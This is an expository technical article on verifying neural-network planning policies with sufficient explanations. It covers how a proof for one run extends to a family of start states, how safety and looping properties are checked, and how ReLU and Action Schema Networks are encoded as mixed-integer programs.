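# Verifying neural network policies with small sufficient explanations

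## Policies, states and sufficient explanations

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to get from a given situation to a goal. A classical planner searches for a new plan for each problem, whereas a policy is a function, fixed in advance, that gives an action for every situation that can arise. Researchers now often train neural networks to compute policies, but nobody can tell by reading a trained network's weights what it will do in a situation it has not met. Running the network from one starting situation shows only what happens from there, and a world described by forty yes/no facts has about 1.1 trillion possible starting situations.

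Often, though, a decision depends on only part of the situation. Suppose three of the forty facts determine the network's action, whatever the other thirty-seven are. Such a set of facts is a sufficient explanation of the decision. Once someone has proved that the other thirty-seven cannot change the action, a result checked in one situation holds for every situation that shares those three facts.

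### The planning model

*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) extended sufficient explanations from single decisions to sequences of decisions. We follow its definitions here. A finite set *X* of variables describes the world, and each variable *x* takes its value from a finite domain *D_x*. A *state* assigns a value to every variable, and a *partial state* assigns values to only some of them. A *completion* of a partial state *z* is any state *s* that agrees with *z* on the variables *z* fixes, which we write *z* ⊆ *s*. The *family* of *z* is the set of all its completions.

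An action consists of two partial states, a precondition and an effect. The action is applicable in a state that completes its precondition. Applying it overwrites the variables named in the effect and leaves every other variable unchanged. Withdrawing cash, for instance, might have the precondition "at the cash machine" and the effect "has cash", and it would leave the weather unchanged. Overwriting a partial state in the same way gives the *progression* of that partial state through the action.

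A *policy* π maps each state *s* to one applicable action π(*s*). Following π from a start state *s*₁ produces a *run*, the sequence of states and actions *s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, … in which each *a*ᵢ = π(*s*ᵢ). Because the policy and the actions are deterministic, the start state determines the whole run.

The goal is a partial state, and any completion of it counts as a goal state. Selvey and colleagues add two conventions without loss of generality. First, every state has at least one applicable action, even if that action is to do nothing. Second, a special goal action, which has no effect, is applicable only in goal states, and the policy picks it in all of them, so one can tell from a run's actions whether it reached the goal. A *property* is the statement about runs that one wants to prove, such as that they reach the goal or never enter an unsafe state.

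### The turnpike

The running example of Selvey and colleagues concerns Yvette, who is setting off on a holiday of a couple of weeks and has to use a turnpike to get there. She can pay cash at the toll gate or buy a weekly pass online, which is expensive and makes sense only for someone who will use the road several times in a week. At the moment she has neither cash nor a pass. Her policy has four rules, and she follows the first that fits:

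1. If she is past the toll gate, or has a pass, or has cash, she drives towards her destination.
2. If not, and she is somewhere other than the cash machine, she drives to the cash machine.
3. If she is at the machine and the weather is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. If she is at the machine and it is not sunny, she buys a pass online.

In the start state it is Friday, the weather is sunny, and Yvette is at home with no cash and no pass. She goes to the cash machine by rule 2 and withdraws money by rule 3. From then on she follows rule 1, going to the gate, paying there, and continuing to her destination.

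This course of action depends on four of the five facts in the start state: sunny, no cash, no pass and at home. The day can be dropped because no rule uses it. The weather has to stay because, although Yvette drives to the cash machine in rain or sunshine, in the rain she would buy a pass once there, so her second action would differ. The facts about cash and the pass have to stay because if she might have either, she might drive straight for the gate. Her location has to stay because if she might already be at the machine, her first action might be to withdraw money.

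The weather stays in the explanation, which points to an odd feature of the policy. On a rainy day, Yvette drives to a cash machine in order to buy online what she could have bought without leaving home. Anyone can spot this in four written rules, but when a neural network replaces them, the explanation may be the only place where it shows.

### The definition

A partial state *z* is a *sufficient explanation* of an action *a* when every completion of *z* gets that action:

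for every state *s*, if *z* ⊆ *s*, then π(*s*) = *a*.

For runs, write πⁿ(*s*) for the first *n* actions that the policy takes from *s*. Then *z* is a sufficient explanation of the sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ when

for every state *s*, if *z* ⊆ *s*, then πⁿ(*s*) = *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ.

A sufficient explanation of one decision is a rule with no exceptions: if the variables in *z* have the given values, the policy does *a*, whatever values the other variables have. In the turnpike example, "no cash, no pass, at home" is a sufficient explanation of the first action, driving to the cash machine. A sufficient explanation of the whole sequence must also include the weather. When the sequence ends in the goal action, a sufficient explanation of it guarantees that the policy reaches the goal from every completion, because the policy picks only applicable actions and the goal action is applicable only in goal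 states.

Adding a variable to a sufficient explanation, with its value in the current state, gives another sufficient explanation, because the new family lies inside the old one. Every decision has at least one sufficient explanation, the complete state, which covers only itself. A decision may also have several quite different ones. For example, if Yvette sets out with both cash and a pass, either fact alone fixes her first action.

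### Counting the family

An explanation is more useful for verification when its family is larger. The number of states in the family of *z* is the product of the domain sizes of the variables that *z* leaves open. If the five facts about Yvette make up the whole state, the explanation of her full course of action leaves only the day of the week open, so it covers seven states. The explanation of her first action alone also leaves the weather open, so it covers fourteen states if there are two kinds of weather.

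The product grows quickly as more variables are left open. In a world of 40 Boolean variables, each either true or false, a sufficient explanation that fixes 10 leaves 30 open. Its family contains 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states, so one proof replaces about 1.07 billion separate checks. An explanation that fixes 30 variables covers only 1,024 states, and one that fixes 39 covers two. Even the first family is less than a thousandth of the whole state space, because each Boolean variable that an explanation fixes halves its share. These counts include any assignments of values that the world could never produce.

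Explanations should therefore fix few variables, which can mean two things. A *minimal explanation* stops being sufficient if any one of its variables is removed. A *smallest explanation* fixes the fewest variables possible for the given state. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation may not be smallest. For example, suppose a policy makes a vehicle brake if there is an obstacle ahead, or if the road is icy and the speed is high. In a state where all three conditions hold, "obstacle" is a minimal explanation of braking, and so is "icy and fast", since neither ice nor high speed is enough alone. Only "obstacle" is a smallest explanation. If the three conditions are the only variables, and each is Boolean, "obstacle" covers four states and "icy and fast" covers two.

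When variables have domains of different sizes, a smallest explanation does not always have the largest family. Leaving the day of the week open multiplies the size of the family by seven, while leaving two Boolean variables open multiplies it only by four.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compared the sizes of minimal and smallest explanations on networks that are tiny by present standards, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, with 16 yes/no features, minimal explanations fixed 4.56 features on average and smallest ones 3.46. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the averages were 11.42 and 9.39. Fixing one or two fewer features would make the family two to four times as large if the features are Boolean, but smallest explanations were harder to compute. Within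 half an hour per dataset, their program found minimal explanations for every sample in all twelve datasets, and smallest explanations in only nine. Most later work has settled for minimal ones.

### Where the idea comes from

Sufficient explanations come from attempts to explain classifiers, which are programs that sort an input into one of several classes. A policy is in effect a classifier whose inputs are states and whose classes are actions. In planning, however, each decision changes the input to the next.

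Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for features of a probabilistic classifier's input that, once fixed, guarantee the same decision however the other features change. Their method first translated the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart, which can become very large. Ignatiev and colleagues instead wrote a neural network as a set of constraints and used a solver to check whether the features still fixed were enough to force the prediction. Their approach works for any model that can be expressed as constraints.

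Both methods were applied to one common voting record, which both kinds of classifier labelled Republican. The Bayesian classifier's explanation fixed 9 of the 16 votes, so it covers 128 possible records. The explanations from four separately trained neural networks fixed between 3 and 5 votes, so each covers between 2,048 and 8,192 records. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested that neural networks may generalise better. However, the comparison is between different classifiers, and a classifier that relies on few features will have short explanations whichever method finds them.

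Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, introduced the term "sufficient reason" and illustrated it with a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. Passing the exam and having applied before is one sufficient reason for his admission, and passing the exam and having work experience is another. Each guarantees his admission even if his other characteristics change.

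The literature uses several names for the same explanations. Logicians call a sufficient explanation an implicant, and a minimal one a prime implicant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the first a "weak abductive explanation" and the second an "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth call a minimal explanation a "sufficient reason", Shih and colleagues call it a "PI-explanation", and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls it a "minimal sufficient feature set".

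*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lets the open features vary only within a small distance of their original values, a common restriction in work on images. In planning with finite domains, the open variables can instead take any value in their domains, so the family is as large as the product above.

### What a verifier does

For a classifier with four yes/no features, one can test sufficiency by listing all sixteen inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, do this for a small decision tree and the input in which all four features are 0. Fixing features 2 and 3 leaves four possible inputs, one of which gets a different class, so that pair is insufficient. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 leaves two inputs with the same class, so that set is sufficient, and no smaller set is. With forty variables, the table is too large to write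 out, so a network verifier is used instead.

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a statement about the outputs. It proves the statement for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. To test a candidate explanation, one uses the verifier to check whether any completion gets a different action.

A toy network from Bassan and colleagues shows how a proof can cover a whole set of inputs without checking each one. The network has three inputs and two output classes. On the input (0, 1, 1), the classes score 15 and 46, so the second wins. Suppose the last two inputs stay at 1 while the first takes any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals forward through the network puts the first class between 15 and 22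 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so the second class wins for every value of the first input. On larger networks, the intervals become too loose to show which class wins, so verifiers tighten the bounds and split the problem into cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each problem had a time limit, and the networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The problems were chosen partly so that tools could make progress in the time allowed, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The organisers also counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place.

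### Why importance scores will not do

Many people associate explanations of neural networks with scores that rank input features by importance. SHAP, the best-known tool for computing such scores, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each feature by how much revealing it shifts the model's expected output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

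Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, the first feature alone is a sufficient explanation, and the second is irrelevant. Before either feature is revealed, the expected output is 3/4. Revealing the first feature raises it to 1, a shift of +1/4. In the other order, the second feature raises it to 5/4 and the first then lowers it to 1, a shift of −1/4. The first feature's score is the average of its two shifts, which is 0. The second feature's score, calculated the same way, is 1/4, so the irrelevant feature scores higher than the one that determines the output.

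Létoffé and colleagues report that the same fault appears in continuous models, and they propose a corrected score based on whether a set of features is sufficient. Some may still find the example contrived, and SHAP has proved useful to many scientists, but this dispute hardly matters for verification. An importance score describes an average over a family of states, which can hide exceptions, and a safety property can fail on a single state. Even methods that return a set of features instead of scores, such as Anchors, judge that set by sampling inputs. When Bassan and colleagues compared their proved explanations with those from such heuristic methods, most of the heuristic explanations were not sufficient.

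## What carries over from one state to a family of states

A sufficient explanation can extend a result from one run to a whole family of start states, by an argument in four steps:

1. Run the policy from a state *s*₁ and record its actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ.
2. Check that this run has the property.
3. Find a sufficient explanation *z* of the whole action sequence, with *s*₁ among its completions.
4. Conclude that the run from every completion of *z* has the property.

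The fourth step is valid for properties that depend only on the actions, because all the runs in the family have the same actions. The runs may pass through different states, so a property that depends on the states needs a further check.

Explaining only the first action would not be enough, because Yvette's second action also depends on the weather. A large family of states also does not indicate that the policy is doing the right thing. *STACHE* (2025) describes a method for finding the connected region of states around a single decision in which the policy picks the same action. In a simulated taxi that should have been picking up its passenger, this region contained nine states early in training, when the policy wrongly drove north, and only three once it had learned to make the pickup. Step 2 provides the evidence that the actions are good.

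### What the runs have in common

Progressing *z* through the actions one at a time shows which facts about the states the runs share. Let *z*₁ be *z*, and let *z*ᵢ₊₁ be the progression of *z*ᵢ through *a*ᵢ. For Yvette, *z*₁ is "sunny, no cash, no pass, at home". After the first action her location changes to the cash machine, and after the second "no cash" becomes "cash". The day of the week stays unspecified throughout. Whichever completion of *z* a run starts from, its state just before *a*ᵢ is a completion of *z*ᵢ.

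Selvey and colleagues also prove the converse, as a step toward the theorem that lets them explain a run one decision at a time. Every completion of *z*ᵢ is the *i*th state of the run from some completion of *z*. We can find that start state by undoing the actions in reverse order. Undoing *a*ᵢ means giving the variables it overwrote any values that agree with *z*ᵢ and leaving the others unchanged. The family of *z*ᵢ is therefore exactly the set of states these runs can reach at step *i*, so a check on that family misses no violations and raises no false alarms.

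The table lists what follows for the most common properties, when *z* explains the action sequence.

| Property of the run from *s*₁ | Does it hold for every completion of *z*? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Yes, if the explained sequence ends in the goal action | Nothing |
| Takes a certain number of actions | Yes | Nothing |
| Has a certain cost | Yes, if each action has a fixed price | If prices vary with the state, only an upper bound carries over |
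| Is the shortest or cheapest possible | Not in general | That no completion allows a better plan |
| Never enters an unsafe state | Not in general | That no completion of any *z*ᵢ is unsafe |
| Enters an unsafe state | Not in general | It is enough that, for some *i*, every completion of *z*ᵢ is unsafe |
| Loops for ever without reaching the goal | Yes, if the explained sequence includes one full lap | Nothing |

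### Goal, length and cost

The guarantee of reaching the goal depends on including the goal action in the explained sequence. Suppose Yvette's goal is to be at her destination with her passport. She has the passport at the start, and none of her four rules mentions it. Her usual five actions take her to her destination. An explanation of those five actions can leave out whether she has the passport, and its family then includes states from which she arrives without it. If the sequence also includes the goal action, the explanation has to specify that she has the passport, because the goal action is not applicable otherwise.

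Once a run reaches the goal, the policy repeats the goal action forever and nothing changes, so explaining finitely many actions is enough to cover the entire infinite run.

Every run in the family also takes the same number of actions to reach the goal. The total cost is the same too, provided each action has a fixed price. If the price depends on the state, for example because the toll is higher at weekends, one can still bound the cost. Writing *c*(*s*, *a*) for the price of action *a* in state *s*, no run in the family costs more than

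the sum, over all steps *i*, of the highest *c*(*s*, *a*ᵢ) among the completions *s* of *z*ᵢ.

This bound may be too high. If the toll is highest on Saturdays and the petrol price is highest on Mondays, the bound adds the Saturday toll to the Monday petrol price, although no single trip includes both.

An explanation also gives a guarantee about the variables it leaves open. Selvey and colleagues worry that a policy might give people different advice depending on their gender. If an explanation leaves gender open, any two states in its family that differ only in gender must get the same action. This follows directly from the definition, but no single run could establish it because it is a statement about pairs of runs.

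A run that is optimal in one state may not be optimal throughout the family. On Friday, Yvette's trip by way of the cash machine is cheaper than buying the expensive pass. Suppose it is the cheapest plan available that day, and that the road is free on Sundays. Her explanation leaves the day open, so the family also includes a Sunday state, in which she could drive straight to the gate. Her policy ignores the day and still sends her to the cash machine first, which is wasteful on Sunday. The explanation does show that no state in the family needs a plan costing more than this run. Showing that the run is optimal throughout the family would also require a proof that no completion allows a cheaper plan, which is a question about the planning problem and not about the network.

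### Safety

Suppose Yvette must never drive on a Sunday. The run from her start state obeys this rule, because it is Friday and none of her actions changes the day. But her explanation does not specify the day, so one of the seven states in its family falls on a Sunday. From that state she takes the same actions and reaches the same destination, but breaks the rule three times. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument were correct, but the conclusion depended on the day, which the explanation does not mention.

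For safety, then, step 4 needs one more condition:

for every step *i* and every state *s*, if *z*ᵢ ⊆ *s*, then *s* is safe.

The condition must also cover the state after the last action. Checking it requires no verifier, because it doesn't involve the network. Suppose the unsafe states are the completions of some partial state *u*. The family of *z*ᵢ contains no unsafe states exactly when *z*ᵢ and *u* assign different values to at least one variable. If there are several such partial states, *z*ᵢ must differ from each of them in this way. A rule about actions, like the one against Sunday driving, needs checking only at the steps where the action occurs. For an arbitrary logical condition, a solver may have to search for an unsafe completion, but it still doesn't need the network.

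Many safety properties pass this test unchanged. For example, the rule that Yvette must never be at the gate without cash or a pass holds for the whole family, because withdrawing money has added "cash" to *z*ᵢ by the time she gets there. A property can fail when it depends on variables that the explanation leaves open and the actions have not yet overwritten.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give an example with several properties. A robot in an office building must keep visiting two offices forever, must visit the break room at least once, and must never be in the conference room while it is busy. They write these requirements in temporal logic, which combines yes/no statements about the current state with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In their example run, the robot never enters the conference room,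 so the safety rule holds whether or not the room is busy, and an explanation could leave unspecified whether it is. If the run instead took a short cut through the empty conference room, and the policy ignored whether the room was busy, the rule would fail in the half of the family where the room is busy.

If each simple statement in such a formula has the same truth value in all completions of *z*ᵢ, for every *i*, then the formula has the same truth value for every run in the family. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the safety rule can hold for every run even if the statement "the conference room is busy" is true in some completions and false in others.

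### Two repairs

One way to repair the argument is to include every variable from the safety property in the explanation. For the Sunday rule, this means adding "Friday" to Yvette's explanation. The result is safe, but the explanation then includes all five variables, so the family shrinks from seven states to one.

The other repair is to test the property while looking for the explanation. The usual search starts from the complete state and tries to delete variables one at a time, restoring a variable if the remaining ones no longer determine the actions. The search can also restore it if some completion of some *z*ᵢ would be unsafe. The safety test usually takes far less computation than a query about the network, so it makes sense to run it first. Adding a variable preserves both sufficiency and safety, so the search ends with a partial state from which no variable can be dropped without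 failing a test.

The second repair sometimes keeps fewer variables than the first. Suppose the rule is that Yvette must never drive on a rainy Sunday. The first repair would keep both the weather and the day, because both appear in the rule. But her explanation has to include "sunny" anyway, so no state in the family is rainy. The search can therefore drop the day and cover all seven states.

Neither repair is satisfactory for the plain Sunday rule, because six of the seven days are safe but a partial state can only specify one day or allow all seven. Selvey and colleagues considered allowing any logical condition as an explanation but decided against it because people find a short list of facts easier to read. That reason matters less in verification, where "any day but Sunday" would be a good condition.

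### Runs that never reach the goal

The argument used so far for successful runs can also show that a policy fails throughout a family, but a run that never reaches its goal is infinite. *Bounded Model Checking* distinguishes safety properties (what should not happen) from liveness properties (what should eventually happen). A finite run can refute a safety property, while the simplest counterexample to a liveness property, such as reaching the goal, is a path that leads into a loop.

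In a finite world with a deterministic policy, every run that misses the goal ends in such a loop, because it eventually revisits a state. Generalising the failure therefore requires explaining an endless sequence of actions. Selvey and colleagues give a bound on how many need explaining. If *L* is the length of the loop and |*S*| is the number of states, an explanation of the first *L* × |*S*| actions also explains all the later ones. For a loop of two actions in a world with 40 Boolean variables, that is about 2.2 trillion actions.

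They add that better bounds may be possible, and the progressions give a much better one. Suppose the run from *s*₁ is in the same state at step *j* as at an earlier step *i*, and *z* explains the actions before step *j*. Actions can overwrite variables but never unfix them, so *z*ⱼ fixes every variable that *z*ᵢ fixes. It gives them the same values, because *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ both agree with the run from *s*₁, which is in the same state at both steps. Every completion of *z*ⱼ is therefore a completion of *z*ᵢ. From any such state, the policy takes the actions *a*ᵢ, …, *a*ⱼ₋₁ again and ends in another completion of *z*ⱼ, so it repeats these actions forever. If none of the explained actions is the goal action, no run in the family ever reaches the goal.

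Explaining the decisions that lead into the loop and those in one pass through it is therefore enough. If a policy makes three moves and then alternates between two others, five decisions suffice, however many states there are. The proof assumes that an action always has the same effect, as in the planning model. It allows the runs to loop through different states, since the values of the open variables may differ between runs.

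Programmers face the same question when they check whether a program will ever stop. *Proving Nontermination via Safety* (2014) searches for a restricted version of the program that never terminates, which turns the question into a safety question about whether the program can ever leave a certain set of states. In the argument above, the families of *z*ᵢ, …, *z*ⱼ₋₁ together make up such a set.

The test works equally well for desired loops. To show that the office robot keeps visiting both offices forever, we explain its actions up to the end of one lap and check that the lap includes both offices in every run. This check is easy when the actions that move the robot also determine its location.

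Trained policies do get stuck in loops. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 small networks to steer a wheeled robot towards a target, using seven distance sensors and the target's direction and distance. Every network had succeeded in at least 96% of its attempts during training, but the researchers used a verifier to find some that could enter endless loops. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that the networks they had singled out were flawed. In one simulated case, the robot turns right, then left, then right again, and never moves from the spot.

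A second scene is almost identical but has one more obstacle, 30 degrees to the robot's left. The obstacle changes the sensor readings, and this time the robot escapes and reaches the target. A sufficient explanation of the endless turning must therefore fix something that rules out the second scene. Such an explanation would help the engineers see which readings to look at, and the size of the family would give them some idea of how much of the input space the fault affects.

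### From one failure to many

The explanation of a run that enters an unsafe state does not always describe a family of failures. Suppose Yvette starts on a Sunday and breaks the rule against Sunday driving. The explanation of her actions leaves the day open, as before, and six of the seven states in its family break no rule. A whole family is safe if *no* completion of any *z*ᵢ is unsafe, and a whole family fails if there is a step at which *every* completion of *z*ᵢ is unsafe. To meet the second condition here, the explanation has to keep "Sunday".

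Every policy fails from a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) describes a planner for problems in which an action may have several outcomes. When the planner finds a dead end, it tries to generalise it to a partial state and then bans actions that could lead there. It stores each ban as a partial state and an action, and the ban applies in every completion of that partial state. Recorded dead ends can also save work in verifying a policy. If *z*ᵢ fixes everything that a recorded dead end requires, no run in the family can reach the goal, so the verifier does not need to follow the policy until it loops.

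### Explaining the property instead

An explanation of the actions can be much narrower than the property requires. Yvette's explanation includes the weather because she would buy a pass if it rained, but she would reach her destination either way. An explanation of her arrival would be better for someone who cares only whether she arrives. We call *z* a sufficient explanation of a property when the run from every completion of *z* has that property, whatever actions it takes.

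The difference in coverage can be large. Suppose there are seven days and two kinds of weather, and Yvette can be at home, at the cash machine, at the gate, just past it or at her destination, with or without cash and with or without a pass. That makes 280 states. Her policy gets her to her destination from all of them, so the explanation of her arrival fixes nothing and covers all 280, while the explanation of her actions covers seven. For the rule against Sunday driving, "Friday" alone is a sufficient explanation and covers 40 states, while the explanation of her actions, once repaired, covers one.

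Ravi and Somenzi, in *Minimal Assignments for Bounded Model Checking*, applied this idea to faulty circuits. They start with a complete record of a failing run and go through the values of the start state and the inputs one by one. For each value, a solver checks whether the failure could be avoided while the other remaining values stay fixed. If not, they drop the value as irrelevant. The result is minimal, but it depends on the order in which they try the values.

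An explanation may need more inputs if it must account for intermediate values as well as the output. A small circuit in Ravi and Somenzi's paper outputs "*a* or not *a*", which is 1 for either value of the input *a*, so explaining the output requires no input. But the circuit computes "not *a*" on the way, and an explanation that must also account for this value has to include *a*. When Ravi and Somenzi used general methods that had to account for all such intermediate values, they could remove only 2% to 7% of the variables from their records. In a run of a policy, the actions correspond to the intermediate values.

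A quite different question, which also ignores the policy's reasons, is when a given plan would work. Muise and colleagues answer it by *regression*, which works backwards from the goal. Regressing a partial state through an action removes the values that the action's effect supplies, keeps the rest, and adds the action's precondition. For Yvette's plan, being at the destination requires being past the gate, which requires being at the gate with cash. Driving to the gate supplies the location, withdrawing money supplies the cash, and driving to the machine supplies the location needed to withdraw it. The only remaining condition is that she starts on the home side of the gate.

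This condition covers many more states than the explanation of her actions, but it does not show that her policy follows the plan in all those states. For example, the policy skips the machine if she already has cash, and it buys a pass in the rain. Muise and colleagues can use such conditions because their planner constructs the policy and can make it take the planned action wherever the condition holds. A trained network's behavior is already fixed, so someone verifying it must either prove that it follows the plan or check what happens when it does not.

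Explaining the property allows the actions to differ, which makes each query harder. When *z* explains the actions, the effect of each decision is known before the verifier checks the next one, so a query needs only one copy of the network. When the actions can differ, each state after the first depends on the network's output in the previous one. A single query then has to describe the whole run, with a copy of the network for every step and constraints for the effects of every possible action. One also has to choose how many steps to allow, because some completions may take longer than others to reach the goal.

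Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, measured how much time the extra copies add, although they were explaining actions. On runs of up to 14 steps in a simple grid world, finding a minimal explanation took 304 seconds on average when one query covered all the steps, and about one second when each query contained a single copy of the network. Verifiers have improved since then, but a query that covers the whole run still grows with the length of the run.

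Their explanations can also fix variables in any state along the run, whereas those of Selvey and colleagues fix them only in the first. This suits systems in which the start state does not determine what follows, but it means that an explanation describes a set of runs rather than a set of start states. Checking whether an explanation covers a new start state therefore requires knowing the states that will follow it.

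In practice, explaining actions from several start states often covers much of the larger family without the harder query. A second run of Yvette's policy, from the same state except that it is raining, produces its own action sequence, and a check shows that this sequence also reaches the destination. Its explanation covers seven more states, so the two explanations together cover every day, rainy or not, when she starts from home with neither cash nor a pass.

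## Checking whether a candidate explanation is sufficient

Everything so far has assumed that someone can prove a partial state *z* to be a sufficient explanation of an action *a*. To do that, algorithms look for an exception. They write the policy as a set of constraints linking each state *s* to the action chosen there, and ask a solver to

find a state *s* such that *z* ⊆ *s* and π(*s*) ≠ *a*.

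We call this the *consistency query*. Any solution is a completion that gets an action other than *a*, which shows that *z* is not sufficient. If there is no solution, every completion gets *a*, so *z* is sufficient.

Rejecting some candidates does not require a solver. The policy picks only applicable actions, so a sufficient explanation of *a* must fix every variable in the precondition of *a* (assuming each variable has at least two possible values). For example, a partial state that leaves Yvette's location open cannot explain why she withdraws cash, because in some completions she is not at a cash machine.

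### A toy network

Consider a policy with three Boolean variables, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and two actions, "go" and "wait", which are always applicable. Its network has two hidden units of the most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁)
score(go) = *h*₁
score(wait) = *h*₂ + 0.5

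The policy takes the action with the higher score. In the state (1, 1, 0) the scores are 2 and 0.5, so it goes.

To test whether *x*₁ = 1 is enough to explain this, we fix *x*₁ and leave the other two variables open. The input to the first unit is 1 + *x*₂, so "go" scores at least 1. The input to the second unit is *x*₃ − 1, which is never positive, so *h*₂ is 0 and "wait" scores 0.5. "Go" scores higher in all four completions, so the query has no solution and *x*₁ = 1 is a sufficient explanation.

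The candidate *x*₂ = 1 is not sufficient, and one counterexample is enough to show this. In the state (0, 1, 0), the input to the first unit is 0, "go" scores 0, "wait" scores 0.5, and the policy waits.

The proof for *x*₁ = 1 was easy because fixing that variable left each unit on one side of zero, which made the network linear. In a larger network, many units can still fall on either side of zero, and the solver has to consider the combinations.

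### Encoding a ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Good solvers for such programs existed long before anyone wanted to verify neural networks, so researchers translated networks into this form. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an exact translation of a ReLU with input *t* and output *y*. It needs a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on *t*, and a switch *δ* that is either 0 or 1:

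*y* ≥ *t*
*y* ≥ 0
*y* ≤ *u* · *δ*
*y* ≤ *t* − *l* · (1 − *δ*)

If *δ* = 1, the first and last lines force *y* = *t*. If *δ* = 0, the middle two force *y* = 0, and the first then requires *t* ≤ 0. Either way, *y* equals the ReLU's output.

A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no switch. When all three variables of the toy network are open, the input to *h*₁ lies between −1 and 2, so the unit needs a switch. Fixing *x*₁ = 1 narrows the range to between 1 and 2, so the unit no longer needs one.

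Solvers usually begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier, and then force the switches to 0 or 1 one at a time. The easier problem also allows false outputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of the unit ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5), whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the true output is 0, but setting the switch to 0.5 allows an output of 0.25. The strength of this encoding depends heavily on the bounds written into it (*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, 2023).

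Tjeng and colleagues measured how the choice of bounds affects queries about a classifier of handwritten digits. A query took 3.5 seconds on average with bounds computed for the set of inputs under test, and 58 seconds with bounds that had to hold for every possible image. The solver explored about 650 cases with the more general bounds, instead of two. Selvey and colleagues save time by building their constraints once per planning problem and adding only the values in *z* for each query, but any bounds in the shared constraints have to hold for every state.

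### Encoding the choice of action

The solver also needs to know how the policy turns scores into an action. Selvey and colleagues give each action *b* two binary variables, *E_b* for "applicable" and *C_b* for "chosen", and write *V* for the highest score among the applicable actions. The constraints are:

- exactly one action has *C_b* = 1;
- if *C_b* = 1, then *E_b* = 1 and score(*b*) ≥ *V*;
- if *E_b* = 1, then *V* ≥ score(*b*).

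To test an explanation of *a*, they add *C_a* = 0 and the values in *z*.

These constraints let the solver choose any action tied for the highest score, but the real policy has no such freedom. Changing the constant in the toy network from 0.5 to 1 makes both actions score 1 in the state (1, 0, 0). If the policy breaks ties in favour of "go", *x*₁ = 1 is still sufficient, but the solver will report this state as an exception. To prevent this, Selvey and colleagues put the actions in a fixed order and require the chosen action to be the first of those with the highest score.

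The extra constraints slow the solver down a great deal, so the first query omits them. If this query has no solution even when the solver may break ties in any way, then *z* is sufficient. The query is run again with the ordering included only if the solver returns a state in which *a* ties with the chosen action. Such ties are common in problems with interchangeable objects. For example, one policy controlled a robot that carries balls between rooms, and it often gave the same score to picking up any ball in the room.

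### Encoding an Action Schema Network

The policies in that work are Action Schema Networks rather than plain ReLU networks. *ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) describes this architecture, whose connections depend on the planning problem. Layers with one module per action alternate with layers that have one module per proposition (a statement such as "Yvette is at home"). An action module and a proposition module are connected only if the proposition appears in the action's precondition or effect. Modules for actions of the same type share weights, so a policy trained on small problems also runs on larger ones.

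Translating such a network takes four more ingredients.

**Applicability.** Each action module in the first layer receives a signal that indicates whether its action is applicable. A partial state may not determine this signal, so the solver must derive it from the propositions. Let *S_p* be 1 if proposition *p* is true and 0 otherwise, and let *E_b* be the signal for an action *b* with *k* preconditions. The constraints are *E_b* ≤ *S_p* for each precondition *p*, and *E_b* ≥ 1 − *k* + (the sum of *S_p* over all the preconditions). Together they make *E_b* equal 1 if all *k* preconditions are true and 0 otherwise.

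**One value per variable.** The network's inputs are separate true/false propositions, so without a further constraint the solver could put Yvette at home and at the toll gate at once. For each variable, Selvey and colleagues require the propositions that give it a value to add up to at most 1. This still allows a variable to have no value. If the variable has a value in every real state, the query also covers inputs that are not states. A proof that a candidate is sufficient remains valid, but the solver may reject a sufficient candidate because of one of these impossible inputs.

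A proposition may be connected to any number of actions of the same type, so its module uses max-pooling, which takes the largest of their outputs. Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum with one switch per input and require exactly one switch to be on. The output must be at least as large as every input and no larger than the input whose switch is on. An input can be left out if its upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound.

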